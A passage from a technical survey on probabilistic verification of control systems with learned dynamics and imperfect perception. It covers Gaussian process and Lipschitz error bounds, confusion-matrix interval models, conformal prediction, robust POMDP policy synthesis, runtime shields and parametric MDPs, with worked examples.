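where $f$ is the true function. The usual theorems provide such a $\beta$ for a chosen confidence level, but they assume a known limit on the function's norm, a measure of how large and how wiggly it is relative to the chosen kernel. They also assume a limit on how heavy the tails of the noise are. With $\beta = 3$ and $\sigma = 0.03$ metres, the prediction error is at most 0.09 metres, and the operator could use it like the 0.1 metres in the corridor.

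In practice, people often fit the kernel's settings to the same data, which the simplest theorems don't allow. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) cites a work on uniform error bounds for unknown settings. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) cites another that covers noise with bounded support.

A neural network comes with no comparable bound. A low average error on test data doesn't limit the error at any particular point, and a planner may steer the system to states that are rare in the test data. One can still derive a bound from Lipschitz constants. Let $N$ be the network, and suppose every point $x$ lies within a distance $r$ of some training point $x_i$ where the network's error is at most $e$. Going from $x$ to $x_i$ and back gives

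$$|f(x) - N(x)| \le L_f\, r + e + L_N\, r.$$

If $L_N = L_f = 1$, $r = 0.04$ and $e = 0.02$, the bound is 0.10. Software can bound $L_N$ from the network's weights, but $L_f$, the constant of the true dynamics, again has to come from another source. The argument also requires noise-free training data, because otherwise $e$ cannot be observed.

The noise distribution may be uncertain as well. Gracia, Boskos and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty*, point out that work on learned dynamics tends to neglect this uncertainty. They assume that the dynamics are known and that the noise distribution lies in a Wasserstein ball around a nominal one. They first compute intervals from the nominal distribution to cover the error from using cells, then enlarge the sets to cover the other distributions in the ball. Their method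 allows transitions that are possible in some models and impossible in others. This matters when the nominal distribution comes from samples, because a sample always has a largest value even if the true noise is unbounded.

| Approach | What the user has to supply | What the data provide |
|---|---|---|
| Badings and colleagues | Linear equations and a set containing the parameters | Noise samples |
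| Gracia and colleagues | The dynamics and the radius of the Wasserstein ball | Possibly the nominal noise distribution |
| Nazeri and colleagues; DARSY | A Lipschitz constant | Noisy transitions |
| Gaussian process | Limits on the function's norm and on the noise | Noisy transitions |
| Neural network, with the bound above | A Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics | Noise-free transitions |

Each approach thus needs at least one number or set that limits how the system can behave where nobody has observed it. Engineers can often justify such a limit from physics, but a limit on a person's behaviour is much harder to find.

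### How the number of cells grows

With 20 cells along each dimension, a two-dimensional space has 400 cells, a four-dimensional one has 160,000 and a six-dimensional one has 64 million. The benchmark drone moved along a line and had two state variables, position and speed. A drone that flies in three dimensions has six, and a grid of the same resolution would have about 111 million cells. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by $2^d$ in $d$ dimensions.

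If the dynamics are unknown, the amount of data needed grows with the number of cells. In DARSY's pendulum example, two state variables with 200 cells each and three inputs give 120,000 combinations, each of which needs its own samples. With known linear equations, the same noise samples can be used for every cell, so only the computation grows. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses both constructions, a linear one in which only the noise distribution is unknown and a nonlinear one that relies on a Lipschitz bound.

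More sophisticated ways of choosing the cells help only to a degree. According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), current algorithms either take a long time to find a small abstraction or quickly produce a very large one. The paper describes an alternative that uses no cells, in which a neural network learns a certificate, a function whose properties prove that the system meets its requirement.

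### Putting the learned model into the verification problem

An abstraction reduces a learned model to a collection of sets and then discards the model. Maaz and Chan (2025), in *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, keep the model and encode it in the optimisation problem. Their main motivation is healthcare, where a machine-learning model might predict a patient's transition probabilities between states of health from features such as age. A health agency might then ask whether a drug's expected cost stays below a threshold for every patient in a certain group. The uncertainty is about which patient in the group is being considered.

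Let $z$ be the patient's features and $f$ the learned model. Its outputs determine the initial distribution $\pi$, the transition matrix $P$ and the rewards $r$ through linear formulas. For a discount factor $\lambda$, the problem is to

$$\text{maximise (or minimise) } \pi^\top v \quad \text{subject to} \quad v = r + \lambda P v, \quad (\pi, P, r) \text{ determined by } f(z), \quad z \in Z,$$

where $v$ contains the values of the states and $Z$ is the group of patients. The probability of reaching a state and the expected time to get there lead to similar problems. Linear models, decision trees and neural networks with ReLU activations all fit, because linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables can describe them. For models that output probabilities through a logistic or softmax function, the solver uses piecewise linear approximations.

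Keeping the features in the problem rules out combinations of risks that no patient could have. Suppose a patient faces two stages, with a risk of death of $0.1 + 0.2z$ in the first and $0.3 - 0.2z$ in the second, where $z$ lies between 0 and 1. Each risk ranges from 10% to 30%. With separate intervals, the worst case would be 30% in both stages, for a survival probability of 49%. But a patient with a high risk in one stage has a low risk in the other, so the true minimum is 63%.

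The added precision makes the problem harder to solve. The products $\pi^\top v$ and $Pv$ multiply unknowns, so the problem is bilinear and nonconvex, which general solvers handle poorly. Maaz and Chan first compute the lowest and highest value of every model output, and from these the ranges of $\pi$, $P$ and $r$. They then bound the state values using only the discount factor and the range of the rewards. An iterative method from interval arithmetic tightens these bounds, and a standard solver then solves the problem within them.

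Tests on synthetic data compared this with giving the whole problem directly to the solver, with a limit of 20 minutes. For decision trees of depth 8, the average time fell from 665 seconds to 1.7. In a separate test with trees of that depth, nearly all of the gain came from the first, simple bounds on the state values, and tightening them didn't save any time. The neural networks tested were very small by current standards, but the direct approach ran out of time on all of them, even with a single layer of five neurons. The new method solved every network with one hidden layer and most with two, but it often timed out with two layers of 20 neurons.

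The result covers every patient in the group but assumes that the learned model's predictions are exact. If the model underestimates the risk for older patients, the verified maximum will also be too low. The same optimisation problem could account for prediction errors by including each one as an extra unknown input with a lower and an upper limit. Those limits would have to be obtained first, and the synthetic tests didn't include any.

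## Learned perception and hidden states

A controller that looks up an action for each cell requires the robot's current cell as input. A robot with a camera has only a neural network's reading of the latest image, and when that reading is wrong, the controller chooses an action meant for a different situation. To account for these errors, the model needs the probability of each reading in each true situation, which can be estimated from counts on labelled test images. It does not need a probability distribution over all the images the camera might produce at a given spot, which nobody can write down.

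### From a confusion matrix to a closed loop

Suppose the delivery robot has a detector that reports whether an obstacle blocks its path. The operator runs it on 1,000 labelled images:

| True situation | Detector reports an obstacle | Detector reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | 470 | 30 |
| Path clear | 25 | 475 |

Such a table is called a confusion matrix. Its rows can be treated like the rows of the trip logs, so the same methods turn each count into an estimated probability with an interval around it.

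Write $Z(o \mid s)$ for the probability of reading $o$ in true state $s$, $\pi(o)$ for the action the controller takes after that reading, and $T(s,a,s')$ for the probability that action $a$ moves the robot from $s$ to $s'$. The closed loop of camera, controller and robot then moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

$$P(s,s') = \sum_o Z(o \mid s)\, T\big(s, \pi(o), s'\big).$$

With exact probabilities this is a Markov chain, and with intervals for $Z$ it is a convex Markov chain. Confusing two readings does not change the sum if the controller responds to both in the same way. For a network that estimates a number, such as a distance, the operator can group the errors into ranges and give each range its own column.

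In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) first built such chains from point estimates, then noted that these estimates could be off by any amount. They therefore gave their confusion-matrix counts to FACT, a tool that returns a confidence interval for the probability that a PCTL formula holds.

### Three missed frames

The detector found the obstacle in 470 of 500 images, a rate of 0.94. By a 95% Hoeffding interval the true rate is at least about 0.879, so the detector misses at most 12.1% of obstacles. Suppose the robot can stop in time if the detector reports the obstacle in at least one of the last three frames. It crashes only if all three frames miss:

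| | Miss rate 0.06 (point estimate) | Miss rate 0.121 (worst case) |
|---|---|---|
| Frames err independently | 0.0002 | 0.0018 |
| Frames err together | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Using the interval instead of the point estimate raises the crash probability about eightfold. Dropping the independence assumption raises it by a factor of almost 70 in the worst case, and by nearly 280 at the point estimate. More test images would bring the worst case closer to the point estimate, but they wouldn't show which row of the table applies. Intervals cover error in estimating a rate, but not a wrong assumption that frames err independently.

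The closed-loop chain makes this assumption because its states don't record whether the previous frame was a miss. Letting nature change the probabilities at every step partly compensates for this, since the bound of 0.0018 then holds as long as the chance of a miss, given everything that happened in the earlier frames, never exceeds 0.121. But that chance may be close to 1 when the sun is shining into the lens.

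Assuming that perception errors are independent across video frames is a poor default. According to *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), errors in estimated distance are likely to be positively correlated, at least between neighbouring frames. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for automated driving, gives the example of a car that repeatedly misplaces an oncoming vehicle, misjudges its speed and turns left in front of it. The paper bounds the rate of such sequences of errors with a separate formula for each set of conditions, since the conditions can change how single-frame errors combine.

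*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle that it detected imperfectly. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

Correlation between test images can also invalidate the interval. If the 500 test images came from 25 videos with 20 frames each, and the detector tended to succeed or fail on all the frames of a video together, the operator would have only 25 independent trials. Hoeffding's inequality would then guarantee a detection rate of only 0.67.

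One remedy is to add the previous reading to the state and estimate separate miss rates after a hit and after a miss. Suppose the operator collects 30 separate clips in which the detector has just missed the obstacle, and it also misses the next frame in 21 of them. If only the previous frame matters, the chance of three misses in a row is 0.06 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.029. With a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 0.853 on the miss rate after a miss, the worst-case chance is 0.088.

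The operator can also test whole approaches to an obstacle instead of single frames. If the robot makes 500 approaches and the detector never misses all three frames, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the probability of missing all three is 0.7%. The bound holds even if the frames within an approach are dependent, as long as the approaches are independent of each other.

### Two vision systems in simulation

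Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, apply the interval method to emergency braking. A car approaches a parked vehicle and brakes only while a YOLO11 network detects that vehicle. During detection, the controller chooses light, full or no braking based on speed and distance. They divide the distance into bins and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each, splitting the permitted error among the bins.

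Such an interval covers only the average rate in a bin, and a network usually detects better at the near end than at the far end. In the paper's synthetic test, the detection rate falls from 62% at 30 metres to 50% at 35 metres. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve (a logistic regression) to all the data and widen each interval on both sides by the amount the curve changes within the bin. The guarantee assumes that the true rate changes no more than the curve does within each bin. Cleaveland and colleagues then combine the widened intervals with a finite model of the controller and the car's motion and pass the result to PRISM.

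For the main experiment, Cleaveland and colleagues collected 181,000 labelled frames in the driving simulator CARLA, from 500 runs at a constant 6 metres per second. In another 500 runs, the braking system was active and the car started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. It crashed 330 times, so the true crash probability was between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. Their computed range contained this whole interval for every bin width they tried. Without the widening step, the method succeeded only with narrow bins. A model built from point estimates never contained the true value.

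This is good evidence against point estimates, but it doesn't validate the stated confidence level, because the intervals count every frame as an independent trial. A bin five metres wide holds about 4,300 frames from 500 runs. If errors within a run were perfectly correlated in each bin, the intervals would need to be about three times as wide. The closed-loop model also assumes that, at a given distance, errors are independent from one frame to the next. The widening may have compensated for both problems here, but it may not elsewhere.

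*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) verifies a vision-based controller on a standard control problem, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. One network estimates the car's position from a noisy image, and a second chooses the throttle from that estimate and the true speed. The researchers divide position and speed into 1,008 cells, collect 100 images in each, group the position errors into 11 ranges, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each range. The interval MDP has about 23,000 transitions and takes five minutes to build.

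From two reported starting states, the car reaches the top within 200 steps with probability at least 0.9991. Both are easy cases. In one, the car starts at position 0.2, moving at its top speed of 0.07 per step, and the goal is at 0.45. The benchmark normally starts the car near the bottom of the valley, and the paper reports no guarantee from there. Peper and colleagues name scalability as the main limitation, because the cells make the model either very large or very conservative.

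The statistics need two corrections. The printed algorithm divides the permitted error probability among the 11 error ranges of a cell but not among the 1,008 cells, so the stated confidence applies to each cell and not to the whole model. Dividing it among the cells as well would make a typical interval about 60% wider. The algorithm also computes intervals only for error ranges that occurred in the data, but a range that never appeared in 100 images could still have a probability of up to 5.9% at the confidence level used.

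### What a confidence score can supply

Most classifiers return a score with each answer, such as 0.95 for "obstacle". This score can't replace the rates measured on labelled images, because the model uses the probability of a reading given the true state, while the score is meant to be the probability of the state given the image, which depends on how common obstacles are. With the rates in the confusion matrix, a report of an obstacle is right 95% of the time if half of all images contain one, but only 16% of the time if one in a hundred does.

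A score of 0.95 also comes without an interval, and the network's training does not force it to match a frequency. The operator can still use scores by treating ranges of them as readings, so that the columns of the confusion matrix are, for example, "score above 0.9", "score between 0.5 and 0.9" and "score below 0.5". Counting how often each occurs in each true state gives valid intervals, provided the operator fixes the limits before looking at the counts. The controller then gets more information than a yes or no, but the operator has more intervals to estimate.

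### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound the next one. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) explains the basic method, which sorts the errors on $N$ calibration examples in increasing order and takes the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the bound. The next error is no larger than this with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With 500 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is the 476th smallest error. For a classifier, the same idea gives a prediction set, a list of labels that contains the true one with the chosen probability.

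The method makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely in any order. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) point out in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that changing the controller can break this condition. If a new controller spends more time in places where the network does badly, the error rate rises even though the network hasn't changed. Confusion matrices avoid this problem by keeping a separate row for each true state.

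A 95% prediction set also doesn't give an interval for a transition probability. The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new images. After calibrating on 500 examples, we can be 95% confident only that the sets will contain the true state at least about 93.3% of the time in the long run, assuming independent examples and no ties. The operator can use prediction sets in an interval model by treating them as another kind of reading. This means fixing the rule that produces the sets, counting how often each set occurs in each true state on fresh images, and computing intervals from those counts.

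The simplest way to cover a whole run is to apply conformal prediction at every step and add up the allowed failure probabilities. A 95% guarantee over 50 steps then needs 99.9% at each step, which requires at least 999 calibration runs and gives loose bounds. The alternative is to treat each run as a single example and calibrate on the largest error in each. This bounds all the errors of a new run at once, however they depend on each other. A separate analysis then computes every position the robot could reach with errors of that size. If none is unsafe, the run is safe with the chosen probability. The new run has to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, so it should use the same controller.

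The largest error in a run can be far above the typical one, so this bound is pessimistic too. Errors can depend on the state; a camera may blur only at high speed, for example. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the states into regions and bound the error separately in each, which makes the analysis less pessimistic. They report significantly smaller reachable sets than with time-varying bounds, both for a vision-based version of the car in the valley and for a one-tenth-scale racing car with laser sensors.

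### From one belief to a set of beliefs

Errors that persist from frame to frame often have a persistent cause, such as glare. The operator could add glare to the state and use a separate detection rate when it is present. Within each state, errors in different frames might then be almost independent. But the robot can't directly observe the glare or the obstacle. A model with states that the decision-maker can't observe directly is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). It extends an MDP with a set of observations and the probability $Z(o \mid s)$ of each observation $o$ in each state $s$.

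Since the robot doesn't know its state, it works with a belief, a probability for each state given all past actions and observations. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the belief $b$ into

$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s,a,s')\, b(s)}{\sum_{r} Z(o \mid r) \sum_s T(s,a,r)\, b(s)}.$$

Suppose the robot gives an obstacle a probability of 20%, waits, and the detector reports nothing. With the estimated rates, the probability falls to 1.6%, and a second frame with no detection lowers it to 0.1%. But if the same glare blinds the detector in both frames, the second frame adds no information and the probability should stay at 1.6%. Leaving a hidden cause such as glare out of the state makes the robot's beliefs overconfident.

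A robust POMDP replaces the known transition probabilities, observation probabilities or both with uncertainty sets. It is also called an uncertain POMDP, or an interval POMDP if the sets are intervals. Each model in the sets gives its own belief after the same history, so the robot has a set of beliefs instead of one. If the miss rate is between 0 and 12.1% and the false-alarm rate is fixed at 5%, the probability of an obstacle after one empty frame is between 0 and 3.1%.

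Planning is already hard when all the probabilities are known. The best action can depend on the entire history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (Suilen, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the complexity results. Finding an optimal policy is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can solve every case. With a fixed number of steps the problem is PSPACE-complete, and it is still NP-hard for policies that use only the latest observation. In a robust POMDP, the policy also has to work for every model in the sets.

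### Searching for a controller with limited memory

The practical solution is to restrict the policy. Suilen and colleagues look for one that chooses its action at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current observation. Their model has a fixed observation for each state, so uncertain sensor errors have to be represented in the transitions. One can do this by including the latest reading in the state. The interval for the probability of a wrong reading then becomes an interval for the probability of moving to a state that contains the wrong reading.

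For a required success probability $\lambda$, the unknowns are the policy's probabilities $\sigma(a \mid o)$ and a guaranteed success probability $x_s$ for each state. At the start, $x_s$ has to be at least $\lambda$, and at the goal it is 1. Every other state $s$ with observation $o$ has to satisfy

$$x_s \le \sum_a \sigma(a \mid o) \sum_{s'} p_a(s')\, x_{s'}$$

for all permitted distributions $p_a$. As in verification, there are infinitely many distributions to cover. Here the constraint also multiplies unknowns together, which makes the problem nonconvex.

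The method deals with the distributions by listing the corners of each set. This is affordable when every action has only a few possible next states. For the products, it uses the identity

$$2yz = (y+z)^2 - (y^2+z^2).$$

The first term is convex and the second is concave. Replacing the concave term with its tangent at the current guess gives a convex problem, whose solutions also satisfy the original constraints. The procedure then works in rounds:

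1. Start from a guess for the policy and the values.
2. Solve the convex problem around the guess, allowing constraint violations at a penalty.
3. Fix the resulting policy and compute its guaranteed result with robust value iteration.
4. Stop if the result meets the requirement. Otherwise, use the policy and its values as the next guess.

Step 3 makes the answer trustworthy because it separately checks each policy from the convex problem against all the models before accepting it as a solution. The search can still get stuck and fail to find a solution when one exists. The check requires positive lower bounds on the transition probabilities, so the lower end of the detector's miss rate, which ranges from 0 to 0.121, would have to be raised slightly above 0.

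The largest test was an aircraft collision-avoidance model with 175,861 states and 1,905 observations. The probability that the aircraft receives a correct observation is either known to be 0.95 or known only to lie in an interval. The table gives the solver's time, with a limit of one hour.

| Required chance of no collision | Known, 0.95 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 s | 40 s | 107 s |
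| 0.93 | 137 s | 637 s | 1,314 s |
| 0.95 | 274 s | 1,476 s | no policy found |
| 0.97 | 340 s | no policy found | no policy found |

Widening the intervals doesn't add constraints, because the sets keep the same number of corners, but the search needs more rounds. In a maze with only 30 states, the hardest requirement took 49 rounds with known probabilities and 2,122 with the widest interval. The intervals were illustrative and did not come from data. The failures at high thresholds don't prove that no suitable policy exists.

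The policies in these tests have no memory, although memory can matter a lot for a robot with an unreliable detector. The rule "brake if either of the last two frames showed an obstacle" requires one bit of memory. Suilen and colleagues describe how to add memory but don't test it. As with the automata for LTL, each state becomes a pair of a physical state and a memory value, but here the policy sets the next memory value. The same method can be used to search this larger model for a controller with finite memory. One bit would double the aircraft model to about 352,000 states.

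### Blocking unsafe actions instead

A more recent approach leaves the controller unchanged and adds a shield, a program that checks each proposed action during operation and blocks it if it might be unsafe. Scarbro and Mangal build such a shield, assuming that the physical dynamics are known exactly and using a confusion matrix to construct Clopper–Pearson intervals for the perception errors. The method first computes which actions would be safe in each state if the robot could observe the state directly. The shield then keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state, updates them after every observation, and allows an action only if it is safe with probability at least $\beta$ under every belief within the bounds.

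In the paper's small example, the belief in state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. An observation arrives that has probability 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new belief in state 1 combines the least favourable values:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.538.$$

The highest value is 0.871. With a threshold of 0.6, the shield blocks an action that is safe only in state 1, even though most of the range is above 0.6.

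The shield computes a bound for each direction in which it measures the set, using one linear program per direction. Scarbro and Mangal justify the approximation by saying that the exact set of beliefs can lose its convexity at an update and that its corners multiply exponentially. The first claim doesn't hold for their model. Before normalisation, the weight of each state can be anything between its predicted probability times the lower observation probability and its predicted probability times the upper one. These limits are linear, and dividing by the total keeps a convex set convex. A single linear program with the weights of all past steps as variables could therefore avoid both the bounds and the corners. For their largest model, with 344 states and 30 steps, it would have about 10,000 weights, which may well be manageable.

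The guarantee weakens quickly over time. If a safe action keeps the robot safe with probability $\gamma$, then, at the confidence level of the intervals, the robot stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$. With $\gamma = 1$ and the highest threshold in the experiments, $\beta = 0.95$, this lower bound falls to 36% after 20 steps. Keeping it at 90% over 20 steps would require a threshold of about 0.995.

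The experiments compared the shield with a version that tracks a single belief from point estimates. One task was to keep a taxiing aircraft near the runway's centreline, with error rates from a real vision network. Another was to cross a grid with obstacles using only three different observations. Each run failed, finished safely, or got stuck because the shield had blocked every action. The table shows each shield at the threshold with the fewest failures.

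| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Set of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Taxiing | Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Grid with obstacles | Set of beliefs | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Grid with obstacles | Single belief | 16% | 52% | 32% |

Tracking a set of beliefs reduced failures in both tasks, but on the grid it did so mostly by stopping the robot. The ten-point difference in taxiing is a little over two standard errors with 200 runs per setting, and that doesn't allow for the choice among nine thresholds. The simulations drew perception errors independently at each step, so they don't show how the shield performs under persistent glare. The linear programs were too slow for the two larger models, with 82 and 344 states. For those, the researchers tracked a sample of 500 beliefs instead, which gives no guarantee.

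Ignoring the probabilities altogether works even worse for taxiing. An earlier type of shield considers only which states are possible, so it treats a state with 49% probability the same as one with 0.01%. The vision network confuses so many positions that this shield blocked almost every run from the first step.

Scarbro and Mangal also tested a shield based on conformal prediction sets for taxiing, using a different set of simulated perception data. At its safest setting, it failed in 12.5% of runs but got stuck in 85.5%. The set-of-beliefs shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. At the settings that maximised safe completions, the conformal shield completed 25% of runs safely and the single-belief shield 38%. The prediction sets use only the current image, while a belief also takes into account what the robot has seen and done before.

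## Unknowns shared between transitions

Glare can blind a robot's detector at every obstacle, and a wet floor makes every cell it covers slippery. A rectangular model can't express such a common cause, so it allows slippery ground at one cell and dry ground at the next, even if one unknown governs both. The resulting bound is valid but can be far too conservative.

### A slip and then no slip

Suppose a robot reaches a loading bay only if it slips sideways from one cell onto a ramp and then doesn't slip on the ramp. The floor is the same in both places, so both slips have the same unknown probability $p$, somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4. The chance of reaching the bay is $p(1-p)$, which rises from 0.09 at $p = 0.1$ to 0.24 at $p = 0.4$. If the model gives each cell its own interval, the two slip probabilities can differ. The lowest chance is then 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and the highest is 0.4 × 0.9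 = 0.36, so the range is twice as wide.

The difference can change the plan. If another route reaches the bay with a known probability of 0.08, a rectangular planner takes it, although the ramp guarantees 0.09. The rectangular guarantee falls short by another factor of 1.5 with each further slip-then-no-slip pair on the way, or by a factor of about 58 after ten pairs.

Making nature static doesn't help here, because the two slips happen in different states with separate uncertainty sets. A static nature can still pick 0.1 for one and 0.4 for the other. In the earlier two-step example, it had to use the same probability twice because the process stayed in one state.

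Ignoring the dependence between transitions that share an unknown doesn't loosen the bounds if the unknown affects the result in the same direction everywhere. If the robot had to avoid slipping at both cells, its chance of success would lie between 0.36 and 0.81 with or without the dependence. An operator can check for this after planning. If the same value of the unknown gives the policy's worst case at every state, a permitted model attains the bound, and keeping the dependence can't improve that policy's guarantee.

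### What keeping the dependence costs

In their 2013 paper, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem worked out how the difficulty of planning depends on which choices the uncertainty set links. For convex sets and discounted rewards, their results are:

| What the set may link | Policy that suffices | Computing the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing across states or actions | One fixed action per state | Polynomial time |
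| Actions in the same state | Fixed action probabilities per state | Polynomial time |
| Different states | May need randomness and memory | NP-hard, even for a fixed policy |

In the table, "polynomial" assumes a chosen precision and a fixed discount factor, so it doesn't conflict with Pérez's harder results. The coin toss between two actions was an example of the second row. When the set links different states, the robot can learn about one state from what happens in another, so a policy with memory can do better. Even for a finite list of possible models, the best policy may need unlimited memory, according to *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023).

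With rectangular sets, fixing the policy makes the problem easier. With general dependence, nature's choices alone can encode a hard puzzle. Take a chain without any decisions. It picks one of $m$ clauses at random, such as "$x$ or not $y$ or $z$", and tests the three parts in turn. The test of $x$ passes with unknown probability $x$, the test of "not $y$" passes with probability $1-y$, and so on. The chain reaches the goal only if all three tests fail, so the probability of reaching the goal through this clause is

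$$\tfrac{1}{m}\,(1-x)\,y\,(1-z).$$

Each unknown has the same value in every clause, so nature can keep the total at zero exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Keeping the unknowns slightly away from 0 and 1 doesn't make the problem easier, because the lowest total is then either tiny or at least about $1/m$. With rectangular sets, nature could set $x$ to 1 in one clause and to 0 in another. The lowest total would then always be zero, which is easy to compute but doesn't depend on whether the clauses can all be satisfied.

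A parametric MDP is one whose transition probabilities are formulas in a few shared unknown parameters. This chain is a small example without actions, called a parametric Markov chain. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) surveys the complexity of such chains. Deciding whether any parameter values make the probability of reaching a goal at least a given threshold is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in several variables has a real root. This holds even for chains without loops whose only formulas are of the form $x$ and $1-x$.

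The difficulty comes from the number of unknown parameters. When that number is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, although this was still open for parametric MDPs at the time of the survey. With few parameters, software can often remove the states one by one to get the answer as a formula, like our earlier $p(1-p)$. For a circuit model with about 300,000 states, this produced a formula with 4,640 terms in about 90 seconds. But the formula can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

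### Splitting the range of the unknown

A method called parameter lifting needs less computation. It splits the parameter range into pieces, and for each piece it gives every state its own copy of the unknown and computes rectangular bounds. This ignores the dependence between transitions, but the copies can't differ by much within a small piece, so the bounds loosen only slightly.

Splitting the slip range into 0.1–0.25 and 0.25–0.4 narrows the bounds for the loading bay from 0.06–0.36 to 0.075–0.30. Six pieces give 0.085–0.26, and thirty give 0.089–0.244. The true range is 0.09–0.24.

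Halving the range of each of 15 parameters once creates 32,768 pieces. Jansen and colleagues put the practical limit at about 15 parameters, unless the dependence has little influence. They report that for three networks with eight parameters each, lifting took about 100 to 1,000 seconds to determine whether the requirement held for 80% to 90% of the parameter space. But having few parameters doesn't guarantee success. On a protocol with one parameter and 33 states, lifting settled 64% of the range within milliseconds but only another 2% in the rest of an hour. A solver that works with the exact polynomials settled at least 99% in 15 seconds.

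To give a guarantee, the planner must use the same policy in every piece. Picking the best policy for each piece separately assumes the robot will know which piece contains the true value.

### Learning the parameters from all the counts

Splitting starts from a range for each parameter. Schnitzer and colleagues derive these ranges from transition counts, assuming that the formulas of the parametric MDP are known and that one fixed set of parameter values generated the data.

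Their motivating example is a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a message arrives depends on the rover's position through known coefficients. For a version with simple numbers, let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the channels' loss rates, and let the share of messages on each channel vary with the position:

| Position | Chance of losing a message | Interval from counts | Interval after combining |
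|---|---|---|---|
| A | $\theta_1$ | 0.10–0.40 | 0.10–0.30 |
| B | $(\theta_1+\theta_2)/2$ | 0.15–0.25 | 0.15–0.25 |
| C | $\theta_2$ | 0.20–0.30 | 0.20–0.30 |
| D | $(\theta_1+3\theta_2)/4$ | 0–1 (no trials) | 0.175–0.275 |

Each interval from the counts becomes a pair of linear inequalities. The counts at B imply $\theta_1+\theta_2 \le 0.5$, and the counts at C imply $\theta_2 \ge 0.2$, so $\theta_1$ can't exceed 0.3. The interval at A therefore shrinks without more trials there, and D gets a useful interval without any trials.

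The general construction works as follows:

1. Pool the counts of all transitions that have the same formula.
2. Compute a confidence interval for each distinct formula, dividing the permitted error among the formulas that contain an unknown.
3. Collect the parameter values that satisfy all the intervals at once.

If the formulas are linear, the resulting region is a polytope. It contains the true parameters whenever all the intervals contain their true values, so it has the same confidence level. If the formulas contain products of parameters, McCormick inequalities enclose the region in a polytope. Tighter bounds on the parameters give tighter inequalities, so the method alternates between tightening the bounds and updating the inequalities.

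Planning over this region while keeping the parameters equal everywhere would be NP-hard, so Schnitzer and colleagues compare three rectangular sets that enclose it. The tightest lets nature pick a point of the polytope separately at every state and action, which makes each inner problem a linear program. A simpler one uses the lowest and highest value of each formula over the polytope, which gives an interval MDP. The crudest bounds only the parameters over the polytope and computes the range of each formula from those bounds. For position D it gives an upper limit of 0.30 instead of 0.275, because it includes the combination $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 0.3$, which the counts at B rule out.

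The experiments used 100,000 trajectories with randomly chosen actions and a confidence level of 99.9%. The table shows lower and upper bounds on the performance of the best policy for the true model, along with the time to build and solve each model. The aircraft and rover results are probabilities, and the betting results are expected rewards.

| Model | Pooled counts only | Range per parameter | Range per formula | Whole polytope |
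|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 294,458 states | 0.628–0.920 in 688 s | 0.550–0.928 in 878 s | 0.754–0.850 in 883 s | 0.769–0.838 in 4,464 s |
| Mars rover, 1,749,083 states | 0–0.877 in 2,169 s | 0.044–0.922 in 2,554 s | 0.599–0.635 in 2,306 s | over 2 h |
| Parallel betting, 21,006 states | 26.4–40.6 in 2.9 s | 29.7–34.5 in 3.2 s | 31.1–32.9 in 6.4 s | 31.1–32.8 in 117 s |
| Parallel betting, 151,556 states | 13–110 in 21 s | 25.4–31.7 in 666 s | over 2 h | over 2 h |

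Computing a range per formula looks like the best compromise. For the rover, it makes the bounds 24 times narrower than pooling alone and takes only 6% longer. It fails on the last model, which has 185,209 distinct formulas, each requiring two linear programs. Ranges per parameter are less reliable. On another benchmark with rewards, they gave bounds of 24 to 687, while pooled counts alone gave 39.1 to 45.4. Intersecting the two sets of intervals would avoid this widening.

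These gains come from sharing data between transitions. All three versions are rectangular again, so a parameter can still take different values at different states. If the counts give a slip probability between 0.1 and 0.4, each version still gives 0.06 to 0.36 for the loading bay. Combining the method with splitting would narrow that range somewhat.

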